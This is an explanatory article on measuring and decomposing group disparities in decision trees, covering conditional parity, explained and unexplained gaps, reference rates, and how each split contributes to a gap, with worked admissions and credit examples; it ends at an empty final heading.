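# Explanatory variables in decision trees: when splitting on them removes a group disparity and when it hides one

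## Group gaps, explanatory attributes and how a decision tree decides

A decision tree sorts people by a series of simple tests on their attributes and gives the same answer to everyone who ends up in the same place. Lenders, employers and universities can use such trees to decide whom to approve, hire or admit. Many countries forbid basing these decisions on *protected attributes* such as sex, race or religion. The simplest way to comply is to withhold the protected attribute during training, which produces a *group-blind tree*. A group-blind tree can still accept a smaller share of women than of men, because it splits on attributes such as occupation or working hours, whose values differ between the sexes. This gap raises the question of whether the tree discriminates.

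The size of a gap between groups doesn't show how much of it is discrimination. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates this with the Adult data, US census records from 1994 that researchers use to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Women in the data work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. Average income is about 10,900 dollars for women and 30,400 for men. A model that equalized the two averages would assign women a higher salary than men for the same hours, which the three researchers regard as reverse discrimination. Yet hours can hardly explain the whole gap, since the men work about a sixth longer and earn almost three times as much. Presumably part of the gap has an acceptable reason (the explained part) and the rest does not (the unexplained part).

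### An admissions example

Žliobaitė and colleagues start with an invented university, because nobody knows how much bias went into real data. The university has two programmes, medicine and computer science, and 1,000 applicants of each sex. Every applicant takes a test, and an interviewer then makes the final decision. Test scores do not depend on sex or programme, so women and men are equally able by construction.

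| Programme | Sex | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Women | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Medicine | Men | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Computer science | Women | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Computer science | Men | 800 | 360 | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 19% of the women who apply (190) and 41% of the men (410). The gap arises partly because most women apply to medicine, which is harder for anyone to enter, and partly because interviewers within each programme accept women less often than men.

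### From root to leaf

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) includes a small decision tree for credit applications, trained on simulated data. Each applicant follows one path through the tree, starting at the *root*, where the first *test* checks whether they already have a personal loan with the bank. Each possible result of a test leads down its own *branch*. Applicants with a loan go straight to a *leaf*, an end point that carries a decision, which here is refusal. Everyone else goes on to a test of account balance. A balance below 10,354.5 leads to refusal, and a higher one leads to a final test of age, which approves applicants older than 26.5 and refuses the rest.

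Each leaf has a rate and a label. The *leaf rate* is the share of favourable outcomes among the training cases that reached the leaf. The *leaf label* is the single answer the tree gives there, normally the majority outcome. Suppose a tree for the invented university split only on programme. Its leaf rates would be 17% for medicine (170 of 1,000) and 43% for computer science (430 of 1,000). Both are below half, so both labels would be "reject", and the tree would turn away all 2,000 applicants. To accept anyone, it would need further splits, for instance on the test score, or its users would have to act on the rates instead of the labels.

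The standard learning programs, ID3, C4.5 and CART, all choose a tree's tests in the same way (*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, 2026). The program starts with all the training cases in a single leaf, finds the test that best separates favourable from unfavourable outcomes, splits the cases by that test, and repeats the procedure on each part until a stopping rule applies. The method is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the split that looks best at each step and never revises an earlier one.

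ID3 measures "best" by *information gain*, which rests on entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of cases is. If a share $p$ of the cases has the favourable outcome, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when all the cases have the same outcome and 1 when they divide evenly. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the parts after it, with each part weighted by its number of cases:

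$$\text{Gain} = H(p) - \sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}\,H(p_v),$$

where $n$ is the number of cases before the split, and $n_v$ and $p_v$ are the size and favourable share of part $v$.

Take the admissions data. The university accepts 600 of 2,000 applicants, so $p = 0.30$ and the entropy is 0.881. A split on programme gives a part with $p = 0.17$ and entropy 0.658, and another with $p = 0.43$ and entropy 0.986. The parts are the same size, so their average is 0.822 and the gain is about 0.060. The same sum for a split on sex, with shares of 0.19 and 0.41, comes to about 0.042. Of these two attributes, then, a greedy learner would choose programme, even with sex on offer. (CART does the same job with Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared outcome shares.)

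An attribute can separate the outcomes because it bears on whether a person qualifies, or because it reveals the person's sex and past decisions favoured one sex. This formula computes gain the same way in both cases, so the learner does not distinguish between them.

Being at the root of a tree also does not prove that an attribute matters most. Marton built a set of 20 imaginary Titanic passengers to show how greedy choices can go wrong. CART split first on age and classified 85% of the passengers correctly, while a version that looked one step further ahead reached 90%. The size of the improvement means little because the data were designed to show this difference, but greedy splitting can cause the same problem in other data.

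If nothing stops it, the procedure tends to produce large trees that fit accidents of the training data, a problem called *overfitting*. The usual remedy is *pruning*, which means removing parts of a finished tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two common operations. Subtree replacement replaces a test and everything below it with a leaf, labelled with the most frequent outcome among the cases that reach it. Subtree raising deletes a test and one of its branches and moves the other branch up. Both make the tree smaller but can add errors on the training data. In the one-test admissions tree, replacement would add no errors, since both leaves are already labelled "reject", but the tree would no longer show the difference between 17% and 43%.

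### Measuring the difference between groups

Write $y = +$ for the favourable outcome and $s$ for the protected attribute, with values $m$ and $f$. The *total gap* is the favourable-outcome rate of one group minus that of the other, with nothing held constant:

$$D = P(y=+\mid s=m) - P(y=+\mid s=f).$$

For the university, it is 41% − 19% = 22 percentage points. Replacing $y$ with the tree's prediction $\hat y$ measures the tree instead of the historical record.

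*Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, is the requirement that the tree's total gap be zero:

$$P(\hat y=+\mid s=m) = P(\hat y=+\mid s=f).$$

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, illustrate parity with twelve job applicants. The model in their example selects four of seven men (57%) and two of five women (40%), so it violates parity. They consider parity useful when the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, as with arrest records from heavily policed districts. But they raise two objections. If the groups differ in the share who qualify, even a perfectly accurate model violates parity, and forcing it to comply makes it less useful. An employer could also satisfy parity by choosing men carefully and women at random.

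*Conditional statistical parity* makes the comparison only among people who are alike in the respects that count as legitimate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, use the example of pretrial detention: among defendants with the same number of prior convictions, courts should detain black and white defendants at equal rates. All the people who share the same values on the explanatory attributes form a *stratum*. With $e$ standing for those values, the requirement is

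$$P(\hat y=+\mid e,\, s=m) = P(\hat y=+\mid e,\, s=f) \quad \text{for every } e.$$

If programme is the explanatory attribute, the university has two strata, and its historical decisions break the rule in both, with gaps of 25% against 15% in medicine and 45% against 35% in computer science. A gap in one stratum is enough to break the rule. When Makhlouf and colleagues compare their job applicants by education and experience, the model treats the sexes alike in one stratum but breaks the rule in another, where it selects both men and only one of two women.

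Neither requirement implies the other. A tree that satisfies the conditional version can leave a large total gap if the groups are spread unevenly over the strata. Conversely, a total gap of zero can hide large gaps within strata. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, construct a data set in which 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes. In one employment sector, 31% of women and 9% of men have high incomes, while in the other, 5% of women and 29% of men do.

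### Which attributes can count as a reason

Everything in the conditional version depends on what goes into $e$. The attributes available to a tree fall into four classes:

- A *protected attribute* defines the groups, and decisions may not rest on it.
- An *explanatory attribute* is related to both the group and the outcome, and law, policy or an expert has accepted it as a reason for different outcomes.
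- A *proxy* helps prediction mainly because it reveals the group.
- *Other* attributes are whatever remains, such as the test score in the admissions example, which predicts acceptance and has no connection with sex.

Withholding the group attribute from a model fails as a safeguard because other attributes can act as proxies for it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that legitimate features uncorrelated with race are hard to find, and that withholding race need not reduce racial disparities. A postcode can stand in for race closely enough that a lender's model reproduces past bias without any record of race, which is known as the *redlining effect*. The same postcode also carries information about local property prices, which a lender has good reason to want. Deleting every attribute that correlates with the group would therefore discard useful information, and Žliobaitė and colleagues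 advise against it where the attribute carries real information about the outcome.

In the Adult data, weekly working hours and relationship status both differ by sex and both help to predict income. Information gain can measure each of these links. Relationship status accounts for more of the income gap than hours do, but Žliobaitė and colleagues doubt that it is a better explanation, because its values include "husband" and "wife", which are almost words for the sexes. They consider longer hours a good reason for higher pay. This distinction depends on what the attributes mean, which can't be determined from correlations. Their method therefore takes the explanatory attribute as given, "fixed externally by law or domain experts". Makhlouf and colleagues recommend the same, and warn that a decision-maker who is free to pick the legitimate attributes can game the test.

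Even hours worked, which are intuitively relevant to income, give away some information about sex, according to *Paired-Consistency* (2019), which tests a fairness method on the same census data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that about seven times as many men as women in the Adult data work more than 40 hours a week. The data contain roughly two men for every woman, so men are three or four times as likely as women to work such hours, which still makes long hours a fair clue to sex.

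Researchers using these same records have classified the attributes in incompatible ways. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) treats occupation as the attribute that may justify a difference. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model instructed to be fair builds the tree, and its written reasoning treats occupation as a possible proxy for sex and proposes dropping weekly hours too. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) lists relationship and marital status as protected attributes, whereas Liu and colleagues leave them among the other attributes. Žliobaitė and colleagues treat age as a valid explanation, but Liu and colleagues treat it as protected. Within a single paper, Liu and colleagues mark sex as protected in the Adult data and as explanatory in a set of German credit records. Men and women cannot be compared within strata defined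 by the explanatory attributes in the German records, because each stratum contains only one sex.

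## Dividing a gap into an explained and an unexplained part

Once someone has accepted an attribute as explanatory, finding how much of a gap it explains is mostly arithmetic, but one choice in the calculation can change the answer substantially.

A group's overall acceptance rate is an average of its rates inside the strata, with each stratum counting in proportion to the members of the group it contains. For men,

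$$P(+\mid m)=\sum_e P(e\mid m)\,P(+\mid e,m),$$

and the same holds for women with $f$ in place of $m$. Now suppose that men and women in stratum $e$ had the same chance of acceptance, $r(e)$. This is the *reference rate*, the rate that an analyst takes to be correct for that stratum. The groups could still end up with different overall rates, because their members fall into different strata. The gap that remains is the explained part:

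$$D_{\text{expl}}=\sum_e \bigl(P(e\mid m)-P(e\mid f)\bigr)\,r(e).$$

The unexplained part is the rest of the total gap, $D-D_{\text{expl}}$. Žliobaitė and colleagues published this formula in 2011 and restated it in a journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013).

In their invented university, 80% of the women and 20% of the men apply to medicine, and the rest apply to computer science. The three researchers set the reference acceptance rate at 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, halfway between the actual rates for men and women. At those rates the university would accept 24% of women (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%) and 36% of men. Programme choice therefore explains 12 points of the 22-point gap, and the other 10 are unexplained. Five of those 10 points come from accepting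 41% of men instead of 36%, and the other five from accepting 19% of women instead of 24%.

An attribute explains part of a gap only if the groups differ in it and the reference rate varies with it. If men and women had applied to the two programmes in the same proportions, every bracket in the formula would be zero. If both programmes had been equally hard to enter, the terms would cancel and the explained part would again be zero.

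The explained part can also be larger than the total gap, or go in the opposite direction. Žliobaitė and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants were admitted. Within departments, the records showed a small bias in favour of women, so the choice of department explains more than the full 9-point gap and the unexplained part is negative. The reverse would happen at the invented university if 80% of its men applied to medicine and 80% of its women to computer science. It would then accept 29% of men and 31% of women, a total gap of 2 points in favour of women, even though interviewers in both programmes still favoured men by 10 points.

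### Choosing the reference rate

The data don't show what the acceptance rates would have been without bias, so Žliobaitė and colleagues justify their average with a model of how the bias arose. In the model, interviewers score each applicant fairly, add a fixed bonus for men, subtract the same amount for women, and accept everyone above a threshold. If the sexes are equally able, roughly as many men get in through the bonus as women miss out through the deduction, so the correct rate is about halfway between the two observed rates. This depends on the bonus and the deduction being equal. If interviewers marked women down but gave men no bonus, the men's rates would be correct.

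Another option is to pool all applicants to each programme. This gives the leaf rates of the tree that splits only on programme, which are 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. (The 2011 paper gives 44% for computer science, but its table shows 430 acceptances among 1,000 applicants.) Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooling because the reference rate would then include the bias. Four in five applicants to medicine are women, whom the interviewers marked down, so the pooled rate makes medicine look more selective than it is.

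The table gives the explained and unexplained parts, in percentage points, for four reference rates. The middle column uses the original records, which have a total gap of 22 points. In the last column, the only change is that computer science accepts women at the men's rate of 45%, which reduces the total gap to 20 points.

| Reference rate | Original records | Equal rates in computer science |
|---|---|---|
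| Women's rates | 12 explained, 10 unexplained | 18 explained, 2 unexplained |
| Men's rates | 12 explained, 10 unexplained | 12 explained, 8 unexplained |
| Average of the two | 12 explained, 10 unexplained | 15 explained, 5 unexplained |
| All applicants pooled | 15.6 explained, 6.4 unexplained | 16.8 explained, 3.2 unexplained |

With the original records, only pooling changes the answer, because men lead by exactly 10 points in both programmes. Real data will rarely have equal gaps like this. In the last column, an analyst could correctly calculate the unexplained part as either 2 points or 8.

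The average also has a practical drawback, because it would change the number of people admitted from 170 to 200 in medicine and from 430 to 400 in computer science. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that such changes suit some decisions better than others. A lender can approve everyone who qualifies, but for scholarships, jobs and university places they think it may be more reasonable to fix the number of people accepted. By that reasoning, a university with a fixed number of places in each programme has a case for using the pooled rates, even though the researchers use the average in their own university example. Žliobaitė (2015) later called finding and justifying such a standard "non-trivial and very challenging" in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*.

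### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Social scientists met the same problem decades earlier. Kitagawa, working in demography, introduced a decomposition of this kind in 1955, and the economists Oaxaca and Blinder separately developed one for wage gaps in 1973. The regression version fits one equation per group, predicting wages from attributes such as schooling and experience. The explained part is then

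$$D_{\text{expl}}=\sum_j \bigl(\bar x_{j,m}-\bar x_{j,f}\bigr)\,\beta_j^{*},$$

where $\bar x_{j,m}$ and $\bar x_{j,f}$ are the groups' averages on attribute $j$ and $\beta_j^{*}$ is a reference value for what one more unit of it earns. The unexplained part comes from differences between the two equations.

If the attributes are yes-or-no indicators, one for each stratum, the averages become the shares $P(e\mid m)$ and $P(e\mid f)$, and the reference values become the reference rates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies both versions to changes in the labour market and likewise notes that, with indicators for the same cells, the regression's explained part closely matches Kitagawa's. The 2011 paper on discrimination cites none of the three earlier authors, but its formula is of the same type as theirs.

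Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main proposals for a reference all mix the two groups' outcomes and differ only in the weights:

$$r(e)=w(e)\,P(+\mid e,m)+\bigl(1-w(e)\bigr)\,P(+\mid e,f).$$

A weight of 1 gives the men's rates, and a weight of 0 gives the women's. Reimers (1983) proposed a weight of one half, which gives the average that Žliobaitė and colleagues use. Cotton (1988) set the weight to men's share of the whole population. Neumark (1988) set it to men's share of each stratum, which gives the same rates as pooling men and women.

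Each weight reflects a view of what a market without discrimination would look like. Taking men's wages as the reference implies that employers had been underpaying women, and taking women's wages implies that they had been overpaying men. Neumark's model allows for both and assumes that each type of job settles on its own wage. Flachaire and Picard find that assumption less plausible as the number of attributes grows, because workers would have to stay in ever smaller markets. Cotton's weight fits the opposite extreme, in which workers move freely between all jobs. Flachaire and Picard recommend choosing the reference on economic grounds but do not say which is best.

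They also explain why pooling lowered the unexplained part of the university's gap from 10 points to 6.4. When the gap between the groups is the same in every stratum, pooling multiplies the unexplained part by $1-R^2$, where $R^2$ measures how well the strata separate the sexes. $R^2$ is the average share of men in the strata that men belong to, minus the average share of men in the strata that women belong to. For the university this is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, so the unexplained part becomes 10 × (1 − 0.36) = 6.4 points.

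Because of this factor, an irrelevant attribute can seem to explain a gap. Flachaire and Picard imagine adding hair length to a study of wages. Hair length does not affect pay, so it would not change a decomposition that uses men's or women's wages as the reference. But it predicts sex well, so with pooling it would push the unexplained part towards zero. They therefore advise anyone who pools to report $R^2$. However, pooling is only certain to shrink the unexplained part when the gap is uniform. They construct a population in which the unexplained part is 0.2 with either group as the reference and 0.344 with pooling.

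*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) gives a separate argument for the average, deriving it from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. At the university with equal rates in computer science, 21% of women and 41% of men get in. Giving the women the men's programme choices raises their rate by 18 points, and then giving them the men's acceptance rates adds the last 2. In the other order, the acceptance rates add 8 points and the programme choices 12. The results differ because a woman who moves to computer science also avoids the biased interviewers in medicine. The Shapley value averages over the orders, which gives 15 points explained and 5 unexplained, as in the table. This removes the dependence on order, but the unexplained part of the average measures bias only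 if the bonus and penalty were equal, which this argument does not show.

The choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied deaths among men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate on admission, men's mortality was 3.5 points higher. With women as the reference, the patients' measurements on admission explained 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7, which would suggest that the men arrived in slightly better condition. The negative figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so this case alone is weak evidence of a true reversal.

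Quintero and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, the explained or the unexplained part changed sign in 27 of them, and in 2 the change was significant at the 5% level. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the counts were 62 and 10. Reversals were rare in their US labour-force data. Programme choice at the university would produce one only if medicine were the harder programme for women and the easier one for men, which seems unusual. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results for both references. They object to averaging the two because the average can hide that they have opposite signs. With only a few strata, reporting both takes almost no extra work, and it would have shown the spread between 2 and 8 points in the altered admissions data.

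### The conditional score

Liu and colleagues avoid naming a reference rate. They compute the gap inside each stratum and average these gaps, weighting each by the stratum's share of all the people in the data:

$$S=\sum_e P(e)\,g(e),\qquad g(e)=P(+\mid e,m)-P(+\mid e,f).$$

This is the *conditional score*. Each of the university's two programmes has half of the 2,000 applicants and a gap of 10 points, so the score is 10 points, the same as the unexplained part.

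To see when the two agree, write the unexplained part in terms of the same gaps. With the average as the reference rate, it becomes

$$D_{\text{unexpl}}=\sum_e \tfrac12\bigl(P(e\mid m)+P(e\mid f)\bigr)\,g(e),$$

which is the stratum version of the expression Koh derives. This formula gives men and women equal weight as groups, whereas the conditional score gives every person equal weight. If $p$ is the proportion of men in the data, the difference is

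$$S-D_{\text{unexpl}}=\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)\sum_e\bigl(P(e\mid m)-P(e\mid f)\bigr)\,g(e).$$

The measures therefore agree if the data contain as many women as men, if the gap is the same in every stratum, or if women and men are distributed across the strata in the same way. The original admissions data meet the first two conditions.

Suppose instead that computer science treats the sexes equally and twice as many men apply, in the same proportions to each programme. Medicine has 1,200 of the 3,000 applicants, and its gap is still 10 points. The conditional score is 4 points, while the unexplained part stays at 5. The extra men lowered the score because most of them applied to computer science, where there is no gap. The two measures can also differ in the Adult data, where men outnumber women.

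An analyst who uses the conditional score still chooses a reference rate, but doesn't have to state it. The score weights strata by their size, which gives the same result as using the explained-part formula with a reference rate that weights the men's rate by *women's* share of the population and the women's rate by men's share.

Liu and colleagues point out that the score cannot exceed the largest gap in any single stratum. It can be much smaller, though, and because both measures are averages, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in either one.

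### What single attributes explain in census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues applied their formula to two real data sets, treating one attribute at a time as explanatory. The first was a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult data, and the second was 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch Census. In the census data, the outcome is whether a person works in a high-income or a low-income occupation.

In the Adult data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women are in the high-income class, so the total gap is about 19.5 percentage points. The 2011 paper almost certainly mislabels these percentages as average incomes in thousands of dollars, since the Adult file records only whether a person earns more than $50,000. The paper's comparison of men's and women's average pay relies on that label, so it does not hold.

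Relationship status and marital status each explain a large part of this gap. Age and weekly hours explain some of it. Race explains almost nothing, as the formula predicts. Men and women have nearly the same racial make-up, so the terms in brackets are close to zero however much income differs by race. Education, type of employer and native country are also weakly related to sex and explain little.

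The paper is inconsistent about how strongly occupation is related to sex. One passage lists it among the weakly related attributes, but a later experiment excludes it because it is "exceptionally highly correlated" with sex. This is unfortunate because occupation is one of the most obvious candidates for a legitimate explanation of pay.

In the Dutch data, single attributes explain much less of the gap, because few of them are strongly related to sex. Education level, age and economic activity explain some of it. Žliobaitė and colleagues compared these results with each attribute's information gain for predicting sex and for predicting the outcome, and the explained part tended to be larger when both gains were higher. The attributes that explain most, such as relationship status, can therefore be the least acceptable as explanations, because they are closely related to sex.

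An analysis with only one explanatory attribute cannot show that the whole unexplained part of the gap is "bad discrimination", as the 2011 paper calls it. When race is the explanatory attribute, nearly the whole gap counts as bad, but the paper notes that some other attribute may be responsible. An analyst also cannot add up the explained parts from separate runs, because attributes such as relationship and marital status overlap and the sum would count much of the same gap twice.

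### Several explanatory attributes at once

Pay may depend on hours and experience together, so a fair comparison has to hold both constant. The direct way is to make each combination a stratum, such as long hours with little experience. Liu and colleagues did this for all 48,842 people in the Adult data, using working hours, university education, professional occupation and private employment. They reduced each attribute to two values, which allows at most 16 strata. The conditional score for sex was 17.4 points, only about 2 below the total gap. Finer categories might explain more, since a yes-or-no split on hours groups together people with quite different working weeks.

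However, finer categories soon leave some people with no one to be compared with. Flachaire and Picard cite a study by Strittmatter and Wunsch of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland, in which 55% of the women in the private sector had no comparable man after matching on the ten attributes that best explain men's wages. The averaged reference rate cannot be computed in a stratum with only one sex. The pooled rate can, but it equals the rate of the sex that is present, so the stratum adds nothing to the unexplained part.

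Liu and colleagues set the gap in such strata to zero. They found that the conditional score falls as the number of explanatory attributes rises, and attributed this to more of the gap being justified. Some of the fall may come from setting those gaps to zero. In the extreme case, each stratum contains one person, and the score is zero regardless of people's outcomes.

Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore group people who are similar instead of identical. They use *k-means clustering*, which places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each cluster becomes one value of a single explanatory attribute, and the formula applies unchanged. The grouping must not depend on sex or the outcome, so they removed both, along with relationship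 status, marital status and occupation. They tried between 5 and 16 clusters on the Adult data and left the best way of grouping to later research.

Clustering keeps the strata large but makes them harder to justify. Members of one cluster can still differ in hours or education, so some of the unexplained part may have a legitimate reason. The nine attributes left after the removals also include race and native country, so both helped determine who counted as comparable, although no law or expert had accepted either as a reason for lower pay.

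Žliobaitė's survey also describes an approach that uses *propensity scores*. A regression estimates from the other attributes how likely each person is to belong to the protected group, and people with similar estimates form a stratum. The researchers who tried this for discrimination used five strata and reported each separately, but Žliobaitė notes that the unexplained-part formula could combine them. The regression will use any attribute that predicts sex, including hair length, so someone still has to decide beforehand which attributes to include.

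When a company finds that several attributes jointly explain 8 points of a gap, measuring the contribution of one of them, such as hours, is harder than finding the joint figure. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) show in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that some standard ways of breaking a nonlinear model into one piece per attribute can attribute a gap to the wrong source. They prove that this error cannot occur if the pieces do not depend on how the attributes are distributed in the data.

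Koh's method works with any predictive model, including trees. Isolating the contribution of hours requires hypothetical people with men's hours and women's education, and the data do not determine how to combine the two. Koh pairs members of the two groups so that swapping their attributes causes as little distortion as possible, then swaps one attribute at a time and averages the results over every possible order. The attributes' contributions add up exactly to the explained part. Koh demonstrated the method on body mass index and gut bacteria in British and American men, not on a case of discrimination.

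## How splits create a gap between groups

A group-blind tree gives the same answer to everyone in a leaf, so it can favour men only by sending a larger share of them to the leaves with a favourable label. Let $F$ be the set of favourable leaves and $P(\ell\mid m)$ the share of all men who end up in leaf $\ell$. The tree's total gap is then

$$D=\sum_{\ell\in F}\bigl(P(\ell\mid m)-P(\ell\mid f)\bigr).$$

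*Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2022) uses this sum to track the gap during the search for the best tree. An unfavourable leaf adds nothing, a favourable leaf adds the difference between the shares of each group that reach it, and the total for a test is the sum of the totals for its two branches. Differences in separate parts of a tree can cancel. If one favourable leaf receives 30% of men and 10% of women, and another receives 10% of men and 30% of women, the tree accepts 40% of each group and has no gap.

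To reach a leaf, a person has to take the right branch at every test on the way. The share of men in a leaf is therefore a product of branch probabilities:

$$P(\ell\mid m)=\prod_{t\,\in\,\text{path to }\ell}P(\text{branch towards }\ell\mid \text{reached }t,\,m).$$

Each factor is a share of the men who reach that test, not of all men. Marton's credit tree, for example, has only one leaf that approves applicants, who must pass three tests to reach it. Suppose men and women passed these tests at the following invented rates.

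| Test | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| No existing loan | 80% | 60% |
| Balance above 10,354.5 | 50% | 40% |
| Older than 26.5 | 90% | 90% |

The tree would approve 36% of men (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) and 21.6% of women (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9), a gap of 14.4 points.

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) use the same product in *ShapShift* to explain why a tree's average prediction differs between two populations. The leaves keep their values, so the whole difference comes from the branch probabilities. They mainly study data that change over time, such as a bank's loan applications, but the method works just as well for two groups at one time. In one test, they compared houses in poorer and richer areas of California using a tree that did not have area income as an input. The average predicted price was $60,400 higher in the richer areas. More than half of this gap came from two branch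 probabilities: the share of houses with more than six rooms and, among those, the share with more than one bedroom.

### When every test divides the groups alike

If men and women divide in the same proportions at every test, the products are equal and the gap disappears. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek (2025) state this as a theorem in *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees*. Their condition is that the result of each test is independent of the group among the people who reach it:

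$$P(\text{left at }t\mid\text{reached }t,\,m)=P(\text{left at }t\mid\text{reached }t,\,f)\quad\text{for every test }t.$$

A tree that meets this condition satisfies statistical parity.

The proof starts at the root, which everyone reaches, so the same share of men and women (100%) arrives there. If equal shares of men and women reach a test, equal shares also reach each of the two nodes below it, because by assumption the test sends the same proportion of each group to the left. Repeating this step down the tree shows that every leaf receives equal shares of men and women. Each group's favourable rate is the sum of its shares in the favourable leaves, so the two rates are equal. A gap can therefore arise only if at least one test divides the groups differently.

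A split can create a gap between men and women even if its attribute is unrelated to sex overall, as long as the two are related among the people who reach the split. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have a degree, and half of each group has long experience. All the men with degrees also have long experience, but none of the women with degrees do. Neither attribute on its own is related to sex, yet a tree that requires a degree and then long experience accepts half of the men and no women, because every man who reaches the second test passes it and every woman fails. Checking each attribute separately for correlation with sex would miss this.

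The condition guarantees parity, but a tree can also reach parity without it, as the two cancelling leaves show. This parity is fragile because it depends on which leaves have favourable labels. If the tree's users raised their standard and stopped accepting people in the second leaf, a 20-point gap would appear. *Strong demographic parity*, the goal of *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021), prevents this by requiring equal acceptance rates at every cut-off. A tree that meets Quintanilla and Van Horebeek's condition also has this stronger property, since each leaf holds equal shares of both groups. Only such trees have it, unless some leaves have identical rates.

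Real data will rarely satisfy the condition exactly, and Quintanilla and Van Horebeek use a looser version in C-LRT, the training algorithm they build on the theorem.

### A derivation: how much of the gap enters at each test

The theorem establishes where a gap can enter, but not how much each test adds to it. A short derivation from the formulas above gives those amounts.

Let $a_m(t)$ and $a_f(t)$ be the favourable rates among the men and women who reach node $t$, and let $g(t)=a_m(t)-a_f(t)$ be the gap there. The test at $t$ sends a share $q_m$ of these men and $q_f$ of these women to the left child $L$, and the others to the right child $R$. Each group's rate at $t$ is an average of its rates in the children:

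$$a_m(t)=q_m\,a_m(L)+(1-q_m)\,a_m(R),\qquad a_f(t)=q_f\,a_f(L)+(1-q_f)\,a_f(R).$$

Subtract the second equation from the first, then add and subtract $q_m\,a_f(L)+(1-q_m)\,a_f(R)$. This gives

$$g(t)=\underbrace{q_m\,g(L)+(1-q_m)\,g(R)}_{\text{gaps from further down}}+\underbrace{(q_m-q_f)\bigl(a_f(L)-a_f(R)\bigr)}_{\text{gap added at }t}.$$

The added gap is the explained-part formula for two strata, with women's rates as the reference. It is zero if the groups divide in the same way, or if women do equally well on both branches. In a leaf, $g$ is zero because everyone there gets the same answer. Working up from the leaves to the root therefore accounts for the whole gap:

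$$D=\sum_t P(t\mid m)\,(q_m-q_f)\bigl(a_f(L)-a_f(R)\bigr),$$

where $P(t\mid m)$ is the share of all men who reach test $t$, and the shares and rates inside the sum belong to that test.

In the credit example, the pass rate on the loan test is 20 points higher for men than for women, and women who pass it have a 36% chance of approval. This test therefore adds 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 points to the approval gap. 80% of men go on to the balance test, where pass rates differ by 10 points and women who pass have a 90% chance of approval. That adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 90 = 7.2 points. The age test adds nothing, because both groups pass it at the same rate. The total is 14.4 points, as before.

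The formula also bounds the gap when a tree only roughly meets the theorem's condition. If the shares of men and women taking each branch never differ by more than 2 percentage points at any test, each level of the tree can add at most 2 points to the gap. A tree with five levels of tests then has a gap of at most 10 points.

Each test's contribution, unlike the total, depends on which group's branch shares weight the children's gaps. One could equally well use women's branch shares, with men's favourable rates in the last term. The loan test would then add 9 points (0.2 × 45) and the balance test 5.4 (0.6 × 0.1 × 90), which still total 14.4. To avoid choosing between the groups, Bewley and colleagues use the Shapley value, which here averages over the orders in which the tests' branch probabilities can be swapped. In the credit example, this gives 8.1 points for the loan test and 6.3 for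 the balance test.

How much of the gap each test adds also depends on the order of the tests in the tree, and averaging does not remove this dependence. Suppose the bank checked the balance first. Half of the men and half of the women have a high enough balance, and among these people, 80% of men and 48% of women have no loan. These figures fit the earlier table, because 40% of all men and 24% of all women still pass both tests. The new tree gives every applicant the same answer as the old one. But the groups now divide equally on balance, so the balance test adds nothing to the gap and the loan test adds all 14.4 points. An auditor would attribute about half of the gap to the balance requirement after examining the first tree, but none of it after examining the second.

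*Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) notes the same limitation in a method that divides a tree's score for one person among the attributes, where each attribute's contribution depends on which attributes are tested above it. Auditors can add up the gap from all the tests on one attribute to look for bias, but this total also depends on the order of the tests.

Attributing the gap to leaves instead of tests does not help. The shares in all the leaves must add up to 100%, so changing one leaf's share means changing others, and Bewley and colleagues see no good reason to prefer any one way of doing so. When they scaled the other leaves' shares in proportion, the method still attributed part of the difference between the two populations to a leaf that held 25% of both.

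### Leaf rates, labels and cut-offs

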